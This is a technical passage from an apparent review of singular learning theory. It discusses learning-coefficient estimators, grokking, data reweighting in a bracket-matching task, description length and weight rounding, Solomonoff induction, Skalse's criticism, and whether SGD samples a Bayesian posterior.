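Most of the errors above depend on n, β, γ, the step size and the chain length. If two networks have the same architecture and data, and their coefficients are estimated with the same settings, much of the error is the same in both estimates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Lau and colleagues recommend such comparisons for networks whose true coefficients are unknown, and they keep the sampler settings fixed within each set of comparisons.

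Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark supports this advice. They counted how often a sampler ranked two networks in the right order. With the adaptive samplers, the rankings became reliable at smaller step sizes than the estimated coefficients did. A chain that is too short, or whose steps are too small, can underestimate every coefficient and still rank them correctly.

Comparisons can still mislead if the networks differ in the range of their curvatures, because a fixed step size then misses more directions in one network than in the other. The size of a difference is also less reliable than its sign. Plain SGLD underestimates the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, and the adaptive samplers overestimate it at the less degenerate ones, so both tend to exaggerate the gap.

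### Other estimators

The formula for λ̂ uses L_n(w*), so the estimate can be wrong if w* is not at a minimum. Watanabe's original method avoids this term by sampling at two temperatures. The average of nL_n is about nL_n(w₀) + λ/β, so dividing the difference between the two averages by the difference in 1/β gives an estimate of λ. In 2019, Toru Imai proposed sampling at a single temperature and estimating λ as β² times the variance of nL_n. On a quadratic loss, nβ times the excess loss has mean and variance both equal to d/2, which is the value of λ in that case.

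Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, propose a third estimator,

(WBIC − nT_n)/log n,

where T_n is the training loss of the ordinary posterior average, the mixture of predictions at β = 1. It resembles λ̂, with the loss of the averaged prediction in place of the loss at one parameter. They compared the methods on a mixture of two Poisson distributions fitted to 750 counts from a single Poisson distribution with mean 3. The true coefficient is 0.75.

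| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 1,000/log n | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| Variance at β = 1/log n | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The two-temperature method divides the sampling error by the difference in 1/β, so its estimates are noisy when the temperatures are close. Moving the temperatures far apart reduces the noise but increases the bias. The empirical-loss estimator divides by log n, which is larger than the difference in 1/β for any pair of temperatures in the table. Takio and Suzuki think this is why its estimates vary least.

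The empirical-loss method is also less sensitive to bad draws than the variance method, because a draw's effect on a variance grows with the square of its distance from the rest. In one run where the sampler performed poorly, on a four-component normal mixture with a true coefficient of 1.25, the variance method gave 4.07 and the empirical-loss method gave 1.59.

Takio and Suzuki tested only small statistical models and sampled the whole posterior, including a run at β = 1. In a large network, the β = 1 run would have to be local and take smaller steps. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) drops the Gaussian pull, which it calls ad hoc, and estimates a basin's volume directly from a small number of samples.

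## Modular addition and bracket matching: several solutions that fit equally well

In two small tasks, a network can fit its training data equally well in more than one way, so the solution the posterior favours at large n depends on λ. In modular addition, a network can memorise its training examples or learn the rule behind them. In bracket matching, it can learn either of two rules that agree on every training example.

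### Grokking

Addition modulo p gives the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by p. With p = 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. The full addition table has p² entries, and experimenters train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training example right but does badly on the held-out ones. After many more passes through the same training examples, its test accuracy rises abruptly. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

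Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain grokking as a move between two basins that both have almost no training loss. On their account, the memorising basin has the larger local coefficient. The generalising basin has the smaller one, and therefore more of the posterior. They studied a network simple enough for them to calculate some of these coefficients. Its output is

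f(a, b) = Σ vⱼ (uⱼ(a) + tⱼ(b))²,

where the sum runs over K hidden units. Unit j looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them and squares the sum. It then multiplies the result by a vector vⱼ with one entry for each of the p possible answers. In the notation of a general network, there are d = 2p inputs, one for each value of a and each value of b, and p outputs.

### Counting the directions that matter

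A hidden unit has d input weights and p output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four changes nothing, because the unit squares its input. That leaves d + p − 1 independent directions that change what the unit contributes. If the directions of all K units are independent of one another, and the loss rises quadratically along each, then

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

For modular addition, d = 2p, so λ = K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 11 and K = 30, the network has 990 weights, but only 960 directions change the output. This gives λ = 480, compared with 495 for a regular model of the same size. Cullen and colleagues believe this is the first exact formula for a network with a nonlinear activation, though Aoyagi's 2009 result for tanh networks came earlier.

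The formula holds at generic solutions, where no special relation between the units creates extra free directions. With a single output, such relations are unavoidable. Two units with output weights of 1 contribute s₁² + s₂², where s₁ and s₂ are their summed inputs, and rotating the pair (s₁, s₂) leaves this sum unchanged. For d = 4, the formula counts eight directions, but only seven change the output. With several outputs, the rotation leaves the output unchanged only if the two units have proportional output vectors.

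Modular addition has one more free direction per unit, which the formula leaves out. Every input consists of one a and one b, so adding the same amount to all of a unit's weights for a and subtracting it from all its weights for b has no effect. The count per unit drops to 3p − 2, and λ in the example drops to 465.

That correction is small, but the size of the addition table is a more serious limit on the formula. The table has p² entries with p outputs each, so at most p³ independent directions can change the output. In the main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 161,792 directions, which exceeds the maximum of 148,877, so it cannot be right for a network that wide.

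### Which solution has the smaller coefficient?

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden units barely change early in training, so they treat the input weights as fixed random numbers and let only the pK output weights vary. They find that λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or between 115.5 and 165 in the example. Squares of sums like uⱼ(a) + tⱼ(b) can be combined into any function of a and b, so the 30 random units give 30 independent features and λ equals the upper bound, 165.

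For the generalising solution, they let all the weights vary and assume a generic exact fit.

| Solution | Weights that can vary | λ | λ for p = 11, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | output weights only | pK/2 | 165 |
| Generalising | all | K(3p − 1)/2 | 480 |

The explanation of grokking requires the generalising solution to have the smaller λ, but here the memorising solution does. Its value is smaller because the calculation freezes two thirds of the weights, whereas the posterior lets every weight vary in both basins. The paper's other approximation for early training lets all the weights move slightly and treats the output as linear in these movements, so λ is half the number of independent directions at the random starting weights. By the count above, this λ is 480, the same as for the generalising solution.

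Cullen and colleagues allow for a generalising solution that uses fewer than K distinct units, and they replace K in the formula with that smaller number. The result falls below pK/2 only if the solution uses fewer than about a third of the units. However, they also found that the estimated coefficient of the finished network grows in proportion to K, which they took as a sign that the extra units are not redundant. If every unit is in use, K cannot be replaced with a smaller number, and the result stays above pK/2. The growth is weak evidence either way, because a spare unit with input weights near zero can also increase λ by as much as (2p − 1)/4.

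A fair comparison would let the same weights vary in both basins. It would also use only the training examples, because the memorising solution is wrong on the rest of the table, and its higher loss there would decide the comparison regardless of λ. Suppose the network with p = 11 trains on 48 of the 121 pairs. It has 48 × 11 = 528 numbers to fit, so a generic fit has λ of at most 528/2 = 264, whether or not it generalises. The generalising solution has the advantage only if it is more degenerate than a typical fit. That is plausible, given how much internal structure it has, but a formula for generic solutions cannot establish it.

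### What the estimates did during training

The evidence that the generalising solution has a smaller coefficient therefore comes from sampling. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the table, about 1,120 pairs, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. They estimated the local coefficient at regular intervals from the training data alone. After the networks had fitted the training examples, the estimate climbed to a peak and then fell while test accuracy rose sharply. It kept falling for a while after test accuracy levelled off. Runs with other values of p, other widths and other learning rates gave similar curves.

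They also tracked the sum of the loss's second derivatives, a common measure of sharpness. It rose and fell with the estimated coefficient until the network generalised, after which sharpness increased while the coefficient kept falling. They interpret this as the network getting simpler overall while the loss became steeper in the directions that still mattered.

The fall in the estimate may not reflect a fall in λ. Changing only the sampler's settings on one trained network changed the estimates by orders of magnitude, so the researchers kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values. They used nβ = 30, a pull of γ = 5, a step size of 10⁻⁴ and 600 draws after 100 steps of burn-in. With one step per draw, a quadratic direction with curvature 0.1 contributes about 0.05 to the estimate instead of the full 0.5, while one with curvature 10 contributes nearly the full amount. If many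 directions flattened from 10 to 0.1 during training, their contribution to the estimate would drop by about nine tenths with no change in λ.

Larger learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak of the estimate. Cullen and colleagues say this is consistent with a preference for smaller coefficients, but stress that they have not derived it from the theory.

### Training time is not sample size

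In the polygon network, the posterior switched from one solution to another as the number of examples grew. Cullen and colleagues argue that grokking is a different kind of switch, because training time does not play the role of sample size. A grokking run uses the same 1,120 or so pairs throughout, so the posterior is fixed, and so are the odds between the two basins. If the generalising basin has more posterior mass at the end of training, it also had more at the beginning, when SGD was still settling into the memorising basin.

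The coefficient can therefore help explain which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not why SGD took 20,000 epochs to reach it instead of 2,000. The delay depends on the path between the basins, the learning rate, the noise from small batches and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Under some assumptions, SGD approximately samples from a tempered posterior, so it would tend to move towards the preferred basin eventually. Cullen and colleagues cite this approximation in support of their account but leave the full connection unresolved.

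### Does a small coefficient force a readable mechanism?

Researchers who took trained networks apart found that many of them add numbers by means of waves. Let θ = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is a frequency. Then

4 cos θ(a + b) = (cos θa + cos θb)² − (cos θa − cos θb)² − (sin θa + sin θb)² + (sin θa − sin θb)².

Each square on the right is the output of one hidden unit, so four units can compute the cosine of θ(a + b), and similar units can compute the sine. With suitable output weights, waves of all frequencies add up to 1 at the correct answer and cancel to 0 at every other answer. A smaller network can compute both the sine and the cosine with four units per frequency, plus one unit for a constant, for a total of 2p − 1 units. In these Fourier solutions, each unit uses a single frequency, and a plot of its weights shows what it does.

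In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem whether the geometry of the loss forces this structure. The problem concerns the same squared-activation network, with p odd and at least 2p − 1 units, fitted to the whole addition table. Levine considers a ball in parameter space that contains one of the Fourier solutions, and asks whether the exact fits with the smallest local coefficient in that ball must all consist of single-frequency units, apart from units that contribute nothing. The first nontrivial case is p = 5 with nine units.

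For p = 5 and nine units, the generic formula gives λ = 63, which is too large because it exceeds half the number of outputs, 62.5. The formula also doesn't apply to the Fourier solutions, because they are not generic. In the identity above, all four units have proportional output vectors, so the two units with plus signs can be rotated into each other, as can the two with minus signs. These extra free directions lower λ, but another arrangement might have even more of them.

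A proof would link a small λ, which is a fact about volumes, to a mechanism that people can read from the weights. A counterexample would be an exact fit that is at least as degenerate as the Fourier solutions but has no readable form. The posterior would then not favour the readable network, and a small λ alone would not show that a network is easier to understand. Testing the networks on sums would not distinguish them, because every exact fit gives the same answers on the whole table.

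Solutions that agree on the training data can also disagree on other inputs. Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the most degenerate solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that fails on new kinds of input. In bracket matching, one of the two solutions is such a shortcut.

### Two rules for matching brackets

In the bracket task, a small transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and decides whether it is correctly nested. The sequence (()) is, and ))(( is not, although it has equal numbers of each. Li and colleagues, who studied the task in 2025, left out of the training data all sequences that have equal counts but are wrongly nested. Two rules then give the right answer on every training example:

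- Nested accepts a sequence if no closing bracket comes before its partner and none is left over.
- Equal-Count accepts a sequence if it has as many opening as closing brackets.

The excluded sequences show which rule a network has learned. A network that follows Nested rejects them and scores close to 1 on this test, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0. Li and colleagues found that independently trained networks tend to cluster around one rule or the other. The proportions depend on the architecture, regularisation and random starting weights.

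*Patterning* uses this task to test whether changing the training data can raise one solution's learning coefficient relative to the other's, and so determine which solution SGD finds. The argument assumes that both solutions have zero training loss and that SGD tends to find the solution the posterior favours. The paper calls the second assumption a hypothesis.

### How the training data were changed

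The first step was to find training sequences that affect the two solutions differently. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet estimated a susceptibility for each sequence: how much the average loss around a trained solution would change if that sequence had slightly more weight in the data. They drew samples near the solution and calculated the susceptibility using the covariance between the loss on that sequence and the loss on all the data. If the susceptibility is positive, giving the sequence more weight should raise the solution's learning coefficient.

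Many reweightings would work, because there are many sequences to adjust and only two coefficients to control. If the two solutions' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in overall size, the smallest reweighting that works changes each sequence's weight in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. Favouring Nested means adding weight to sequences with a higher susceptibility for Equal-Count than for Nested.

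They started from 30 of Li and colleagues' 270 trained networks and measured 1,024 sequences on each. For the comparison they averaged over the three networks that scored highest on the excluded sequences, at about 0.91, and the three that scored lowest, at 0.11 or less. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Their susceptibility is high for Nested.
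- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead in the running count for at least as much of the sequence as opening ones. Their susceptibility is high for Equal-Count.

Choosing the second kind took some judgement. The most extreme sequences on that side were correctly nested but had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used incorrect sequences that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe.

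The original training set had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. In the Almost Nested data set, two copies each of 18,300 new almost nested sequences replace 36,600 of the incorrect ones. For the Almost Equal data set, the paper reports adding four copies each of 19,000 almost equal sequences and removing 67,100 others, but four times 19,000 is 76,000, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. Both rules still classify every sequence in both sets correctly.

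### Which rule the networks learned

On each data set, Wang and Murfet then re-estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks and trained 100 new ones. They show the coefficients only in a plot and describe the changes in words.

| Training data | Estimate for Nested networks | Estimate for Equal-Count networks | New networks' mean score on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
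| Almost Nested | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | falls most | falls less | 0.497 |

With the Almost Nested data, all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. With the Almost Equal data, more networks learned Nested than with the original data. The scores are averages, not shares of networks. If each network had scored either 0 or 0.91, the averages would correspond to about 34 of 100 networks learning Nested on the original data and 54 on the Almost Equal data.

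Wang and Murfet intended the Almost Equal data to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but the estimates fell for both solutions. They fell further for Nested, so the gap still moved in its favour, as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes infinitesimal changes. They attribute the stronger effect of the Almost Nested data to the rarity of such sequences. Only about 500 in 100,000 random sequences are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal.

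### Was λ the cause?

Wang and Murfet used measurements taken near finished solutions to identify training examples that affect which rule a network learns. When they intervened on those examples, the rule that new networks learned changed in the predicted direction in both cases. This intervention gives better evidence than a correlation between λ and generalisation during a single run, but it probably did not change the learning coefficient itself.

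If a solution fits every sequence exactly, each sequence's loss is zero there and nonnegative nearby. Giving the sequences different positive weights then changes the total loss near the solution by at most a bounded factor, which leaves λ the same. Trained transformers only come close to zero loss, so the argument does not strictly apply to them, but it suggests that the reweighting mainly changed the constant in the volume law.

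That constant can matter a lot. If the new data made the loss 10% larger in every direction around a solution with λ = 100, the solution's free energy would rise by 100 log 1.1, or 9.5, at any large n, and its posterior odds would fall by a factor of about 14,000. The estimates would also change, because the strong pull in *Patterning* (γ = 500 with nβ = 100) makes shallow directions contribute less than steep ones.

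The results can also be explained without the posterior. An almost nested sequence obeys the nesting rule until its last two brackets, but its total count is clearly wrong, so a half-trained network can reject it more easily by counting. An almost equal sequence is close to balanced in total, but closing brackets often outnumber opening ones at some point along it, so the network can reject it more easily by checking the nesting. Choosing extra examples by this reasoning, without measuring susceptibilities, might have worked equally well. Wang and Murfet did not train on a set chosen this way, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

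The proportions on the original data are hard to reconcile with a strong Bayesian preference. At n = 200,000, a difference of 1 in λ multiplies the posterior odds by 200,000, so a posterior would normally put nearly all its mass on one rule. SGD produced both rules, Equal-Count about twice as often as the other. If λ alone determined those odds, the two coefficients would have to differ by only about 0.05. More likely, the random starting weights and the order of the examples decided many of the runs.

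## Programs and codes: what "simpler" means here

The learning coefficient describes volumes of parameters. It does not measure how simple a rule seems to a person, as when counting brackets seems simpler than checking how they nest. But the volumes also determine the length of a certain kind of message, and message length is a standard way to define simplicity.

### Sending data in two parts

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a statistical model, and the sender wants to transmit n examples in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, the sender first specifies a distribution from the model and then sends the examples using a code designed for that distribution. An outcome of probability p then takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the explanation that makes the whole message shortest.

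For 1,000 coin tosses, a grid of about 32 values for the chance of heads, spaced roughly 1/√1,000 apart, is fine enough. Picking one of them takes about 5 bits, or ½ log₂ 1,000. A coarser grid would shorten the first part of the message, which gives the chosen value, but lengthen the second, which encodes the tosses.

In a singular model, a grid of parameters would spend bits on telling apart parameters that give the same distribution. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, therefore list distributions instead, closely enough that every distribution in the model is within a divergence of order 1/n of a listed one. If a share v of parameter space lies within that divergence of a listed distribution, its code word has length log(1/v). By the volume law, the message then exceeds the length possible with the true distribution by

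λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The proof assumes that the truth lies in the model, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that the model gives each of them a probability above some positive bound.

A low λ therefore means a short description only if the sender and receiver already share the model. The code assigns short codewords to distributions that fill a lot of parameter space, and the codeword lengths would be different under another parametrisation of the same distributions.

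### Rounding the weights of language models

If many parameters near a solution work about equally well, it should be possible to store the weights with fewer digits. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal estimate of how many. Rounding d weights to a grid of spacing h leaves them somewhere in a cell of volume h^d. Setting this equal to the volume where the excess loss is below ε, about ε^λ, gives

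(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

A cell with the same volume as the low-loss region may still not fit inside it. Suppose K = w₁² and a second weight w₂ has no effect. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the estimate is 3.3 bits per weight, but rounding w₁ accurately enough takes 6.6 bits. A uniform grid then uses another 6.6 bits on w₂, which needs none. The estimate is right only for a scheme that can use all its bits on w₁.

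The experiments used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. At each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues clamped the weights to a range, rounded them to evenly spaced values, and chose the range that kept the loss lowest. They then found the fewest grid intervals that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less, and compared that number with the estimated local coefficient. Checkpoints with larger estimates needed finer grids. Over much of training, the relation was nearly linear, with R² = 0.98 for the models in the main comparison, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. Models with larger estimates also tended to be less compressible when the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank factors.

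This close fit is weaker support for the formula than it seems. Both quantities rose during training, and two steadily rising quantities often lie near a straight line when plotted against each other. The formula also makes the number of bits linear in λ, while the plotted lines show the number of intervals, which is exponential in the number of bits. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is also large, because it lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40%. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, so the constants it leaves out must account for most of the result. Finally, steeper curvature would raise both the sampled estimate and the required precision, so the correlation does not show that degeneracy is the cause.

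The experiment is more useful as a check on the estimates of λ. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and rounding the weights measures sensitivity to changes in them without a sampler. Urdshals and colleagues present the experiment this way. They say the main limitations are that the estimates depend on sampler settings and are likely to be some distance from the true values.

### A Turing machine as a point in a continuous space

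A more familiar notion of simplicity for programs is the length of the code. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) places programs in a continuous parameter space, which makes it possible to compare code length with λ.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Its program is a table with a row for every combination of current symbol and internal state. Each row gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. One example, detectA, checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has three symbols (blank, A and B) and two states (reject and accept), so its table has six rows. The machine starts in the reject state, moves right past each B, and switches to accept when it finds an A.

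To make the space continuous, Murfet and Troiani replace each table entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries. Each row then takes five free numbers (two for the symbol, one for the state and two for the direction), which makes 30 in total. An ordinary program is a corner of this space, where every probability is 0 or 1. A universal machine, which can run any program it receives as a table, simulates the noisy program for a fixed number of steps and samples an entry again each time it reads one. The probability of a wrong answer is a polynomial in the 30 numbers. After a technical adjustment that keeps probabilities away from zero, K is comparable to the average, over inputs, of the square of this probability.

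Programs that are right on every input all give the same answers and fit perfectly, but for large n the posterior favours those with the smallest local coefficients. Murfet and Troiani caution that the lower-order terms may be important for programs.

Suppose detectA runs for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely. Let w be the probability that the entry "on reading A in the reject state, switch to accept" comes out as "stay in reject", and keep the other entries fixed. If the string starts with A, the machine can still switch to accept in the second step after one such error. On BA it reaches the A only in the second step, so one error gives the wrong answer. The average squared error probability is therefore w²/6 to leading order, and λ = 1/2 in this one-parameter model. Without BA among the inputs, a wrong answer would take at least two errors, so K would be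 of order w⁴ or smaller and λ would be at most 1/4. A second program for the same task, found by random search in earlier work, also gives w²/6, so this entry does not distinguish the two programs.

The same reasoning applies to whole groups of entries. If a program still gives the right answer after any C errors in a group with d parameters, its error probability is of order |w|^(C+1) and K is of order |w|^(2(C+1)). All d parameters can then be as large as ε^(1/(2(C+1))), so λ is at most

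d/(2(C + 1))

when only those parameters vary. In detectA, no single error in 24 of the 30 parameters affects any of the six answers, so λ ≤ 24/4 = 6 for that group, compared with 12 for a regular model.

A volume estimate extends this to all 30 parameters. The first 24 contribute at most 6 to λ. Each of the other six can cause a wrong answer by itself, so it must be of order √ε or smaller, and the six together contribute 3. λ is therefore between 3 and 9, compared with 15 for a regular model.

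A small λ here means that few entries have to be exactly right, which is different from having a short program. Entries that the machine never reads, even after an error, can take any value, so a short program in a large table can have a small λ. But a program with added error checks can also have a small λ, even though the checks make it longer. Murfet and Troiani do not claim that adding error correction always lowers λ. Errors can also affect the entries that do the correcting, and no later step can repair a mistake in writing the final state. The coefficient also depends on the universal machine, the noise and the time limit.

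### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by averaging over all programs. Let M(z) be the probability that a universal machine fed endless random bits produces output beginning with the string z. Equivalently, every program of ℓ bits that is just long enough to produce z adds 2^(−ℓ) to M(z), so short programs count most. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the predicted probability of the next symbol as M of the extended string divided by M of the string so far. No program can compute M exactly, but a program can approximate it from below.

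Troiani and Murfet relate M to the free energy F_n. They consider models whose prior and likelihood are computable, with probabilities that change at a bounded rate as the parameters move and stay above a positive bound. For each such model, they construct a single machine that produces any string z with the probability that the model gives z when averaged over its prior, correct to within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, in either direction. The factor is the same for every string and every n. Since M includes this machine's programs,

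−log M(data) ≤ F_n + a constant,

where the constant covers the length of the machine's own code. Under the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, one can replace F_n by his free energy formula, so λ is the coefficient of log n in the bound.

The smallest example has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, uniform between 0 and 1, and each symbol is 1 with probability (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The machine draws the first symbol using the parameters at the centre of the square. It then uses two random bits to choose a quadrant and draws the second symbol using that quadrant's centre. It keeps subdividing so that the log-probability of the t-th symbol is off by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, which gives the factor.

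After a million symbols the machine has subdivided 39 times, which takes 78 bits. The penalty in the free energy is much smaller because many different choices of cell give nearly the same predictions, and M adds up their probabilities. Without sampling noise, the penalties are:

| True chance of a 1 | λ | Penalty, n = 1,000 | Penalty, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/16 | 1/2 | 1.1 bits | 5.8 bits |
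| 1/4 | 1 | 4.3 bits | 14.3 bits |

If the true chance is 5/16, only the sum w₁ + w₂ has to be close to 1. If it is 1/4, both parameters have to be close to zero, because neither can be negative. The model and the prior are the same in both rows, so the difference in λ comes entirely from the true chance.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, and M can do better. A program that contains the number 5/16 and samples with that probability has no parameter to learn. If the true probability is 5/16, −log M exceeds nL_n(w₀) by at most a constant, with no log n term. The λ log n term can be unavoidable only if the true distribution has no short exact description. The theorem shows that Solomonoff's mixture can predict about as well as any such Bayesian model, but it doesn't imply that functions with short programs have small learning coefficients.

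### Skalse's objection

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which Joar Skalse posted in November 2023, is about this gap between short programs and small coefficients. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data and fail on new data, yet training usually finds a function that works on both. Skalse attributes this to a bias towards simple functions. He argues that a Bayesian learner's bias depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting. In his view, singular learning theory "abstracts away from both", so it cannot explain why networks generalise. Its theorem guarantees good predictions relative to the learner's own prior, which helps only if that prior suits real problems.

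His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters,

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅,

fitted to the single point (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, so the learner would prefer the least simple of the five.

That is not quite right. The derivative of f(1) with respect to θ₁ is always 1, so the perfect fits form a smooth surface, and λ is 1/2 everywhere on it. If the inputs vary, at most one of the five functions can be the truth, and λ is 5/2 whichever it is. Only the multiplicity differs, rising from 7 for the constant function to 11 for x⁴. This does favour x⁴, as he says, but by a power of log n, not a power of n.

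A smaller model illustrates his point correctly. Let f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, with varied inputs and Gaussian noise. If the truth is x⁴, K behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶ and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the truth is the constant 1, K behaves like a² + (b − 1)² and λ = 1. The learner therefore predicts better when the truth is x⁴. Writing the same functions as a³x⁴ + b reverses the two values. λ is invariant under changes of coordinates that are smooth in both directions, but the map b ↦ b³ has no smooth inverse at zero. The parametrisation of the model class therefore affects which functions have a small λ.

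### How far the replies meet it

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that the theory does take the parameter-function map into account, because λ depends on the truth, the prior and the map. It adds that the expected error λ/n is a real result about generalisation. Both points are correct, and they answer the claim that the theory ignores the map. But the theorem covers good and bad maps alike, so one still has to calculate which functions have a small λ.

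For neural networks, a reply under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives part of that calculation. If a network of width 3 generates the data and a network of width 4 learns them, the spare unit creates free directions that would not exist if the data required all four units. Exact results for tanh and linear networks also show that λ falls when fewer units or a lower rank would be enough. So for these families we know something about which functions have a small λ. Skalse accepts that small λ and simplicity probably go together in neural networks, but he replies that the argument helps only if small networks describe the world well, which the theory does not establish.

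Daniel Murfet separated two questions in the same discussion. The first is how a model with more parameters than the BIC would allow can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-sample limit, the conditions of the theorems and the use of gradient descent. The second is why neural networks, among all singular models, do well on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory does not answer this, although he thinks it reduces the question to why λ is small in that case. Skalse replied that this was his criticism. The main objection therefore stands, and Murfet accepted that some introductory posts had encouraged readers to believe otherwise. The summary of a later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still states that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

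Skalse also objects to the large-sample limit, because classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions when data are unlimited. The coefficient adds to those guarantees by giving the size of the average error for a particular truth, whereas the classical bounds cover the worst case. Murfet calls its accuracy for large networks an empirical question and cites the polygon network, where the formula worked at a few hundred examples. That network has only 18 parameters, though, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that at finite data the errors may grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

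Skalse's own explanation is that randomly chosen network weights produce a function f with probability roughly 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and that training resembles random sampling among the weights that fit. Another commenter pointed out that any map from parameters to functions gives complicated functions a low probability if the map has a short description, and that this includes maps for polynomials that generalise badly. This leaves unexplained why networks give a high probability to more of the useful simple functions than other models do. Skalse also assumes that real problems tend to have short programs, which he says mathematics cannot establish because it is a claim about the world.

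## Image and language models: does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Skalse's explanation of generalisation assumes that training resembles random sampling among the weights that fit the training data. Singular learning theory needs a similar assumption to explain trained networks, because its theorems describe posteriors but people train networks with SGD.

### When SGD samples from a posterior

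SGD never settles completely if its step size stays constant, because each small batch gives a slightly different gradient. Near a minimum with curvature h in one direction, the gradient pulls the weight back while the batch noise pushes it around. With learning rate η, batch size B and per-example gradients of variance s², the weight's long-run variance is about ηs²/(2Bh). The tempered posterior has variance 1/(nβh) in the same direction. The two agree if

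nβ = 2B/(ηs²).

With η = 0.1, batches of 100 and s = 1, nβ is 2,000. For a training set of 50,000 examples, this gives β = 0.04. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch lowers β, which means a higher temperature.

Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei developed this comparison in 2017. Their model requires quadratic minima, and *Almost Bayesian* points out that neural networks do not meet this condition.

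In experiments reported in 2020, Chris Mingard, Skalse and two co-authors found that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of functions in randomly initialised networks. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until some of them fitted the training data. On simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. This suggests that the volume of good solutions can explain generalisation without any special contribution from SGD, at least on small problems.

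### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula for nβ gives a single temperature only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. If the model matches the true distribution, the covariance of the per-example gradients equals the Hessian at the optimum, so s² equals h in each direction. SGD's variance is then η/(2B) in every direction, regardless of curvature. For curvatures of 100 and 1, a posterior is ten times narrower in the steeper direction, while SGD spreads equally far in both.

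The noise in SGD also varies with the weights. Take the model y = abx + noise of variance 1, with x = ±1 and a true function of zero. If g is the derivative of a batch's loss with respect to ab, one SGD step changes a by −ηbg and b by −ηag, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². With η = 0.1 and one fresh example per step, this difference halves about every 70 steps, and both weights eventually approach zero. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to a²b², so the minima form the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The posterior mass near their crossing, relative to the mass elsewhere on the lines, grows only like log n. SGD can therefore concentrate near a singular point much more strongly than the posterior does.

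In other cases the noise disappears. If a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the gradient is zero on every batch and SGD stops moving, so it cannot explore the set of exact fits as a posterior sampler would.

Training also ends before the starting point stops mattering. With a learning rate of 0.01, 50,000 steps of gradient descent leave 61% of the initial displacement in a direction with curvature 0.001, and all of it in a direction along which the loss is constant. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, even SGLD, which is designed to sample from the posterior, would need unrealistically long runs to do so across a whole deep network. Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, who wrote the paper, think real training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. They find a weaker hypothesis more plausible, in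 which training ends up in each basin with probability roughly proportional to its volume but does not sample correctly within it.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

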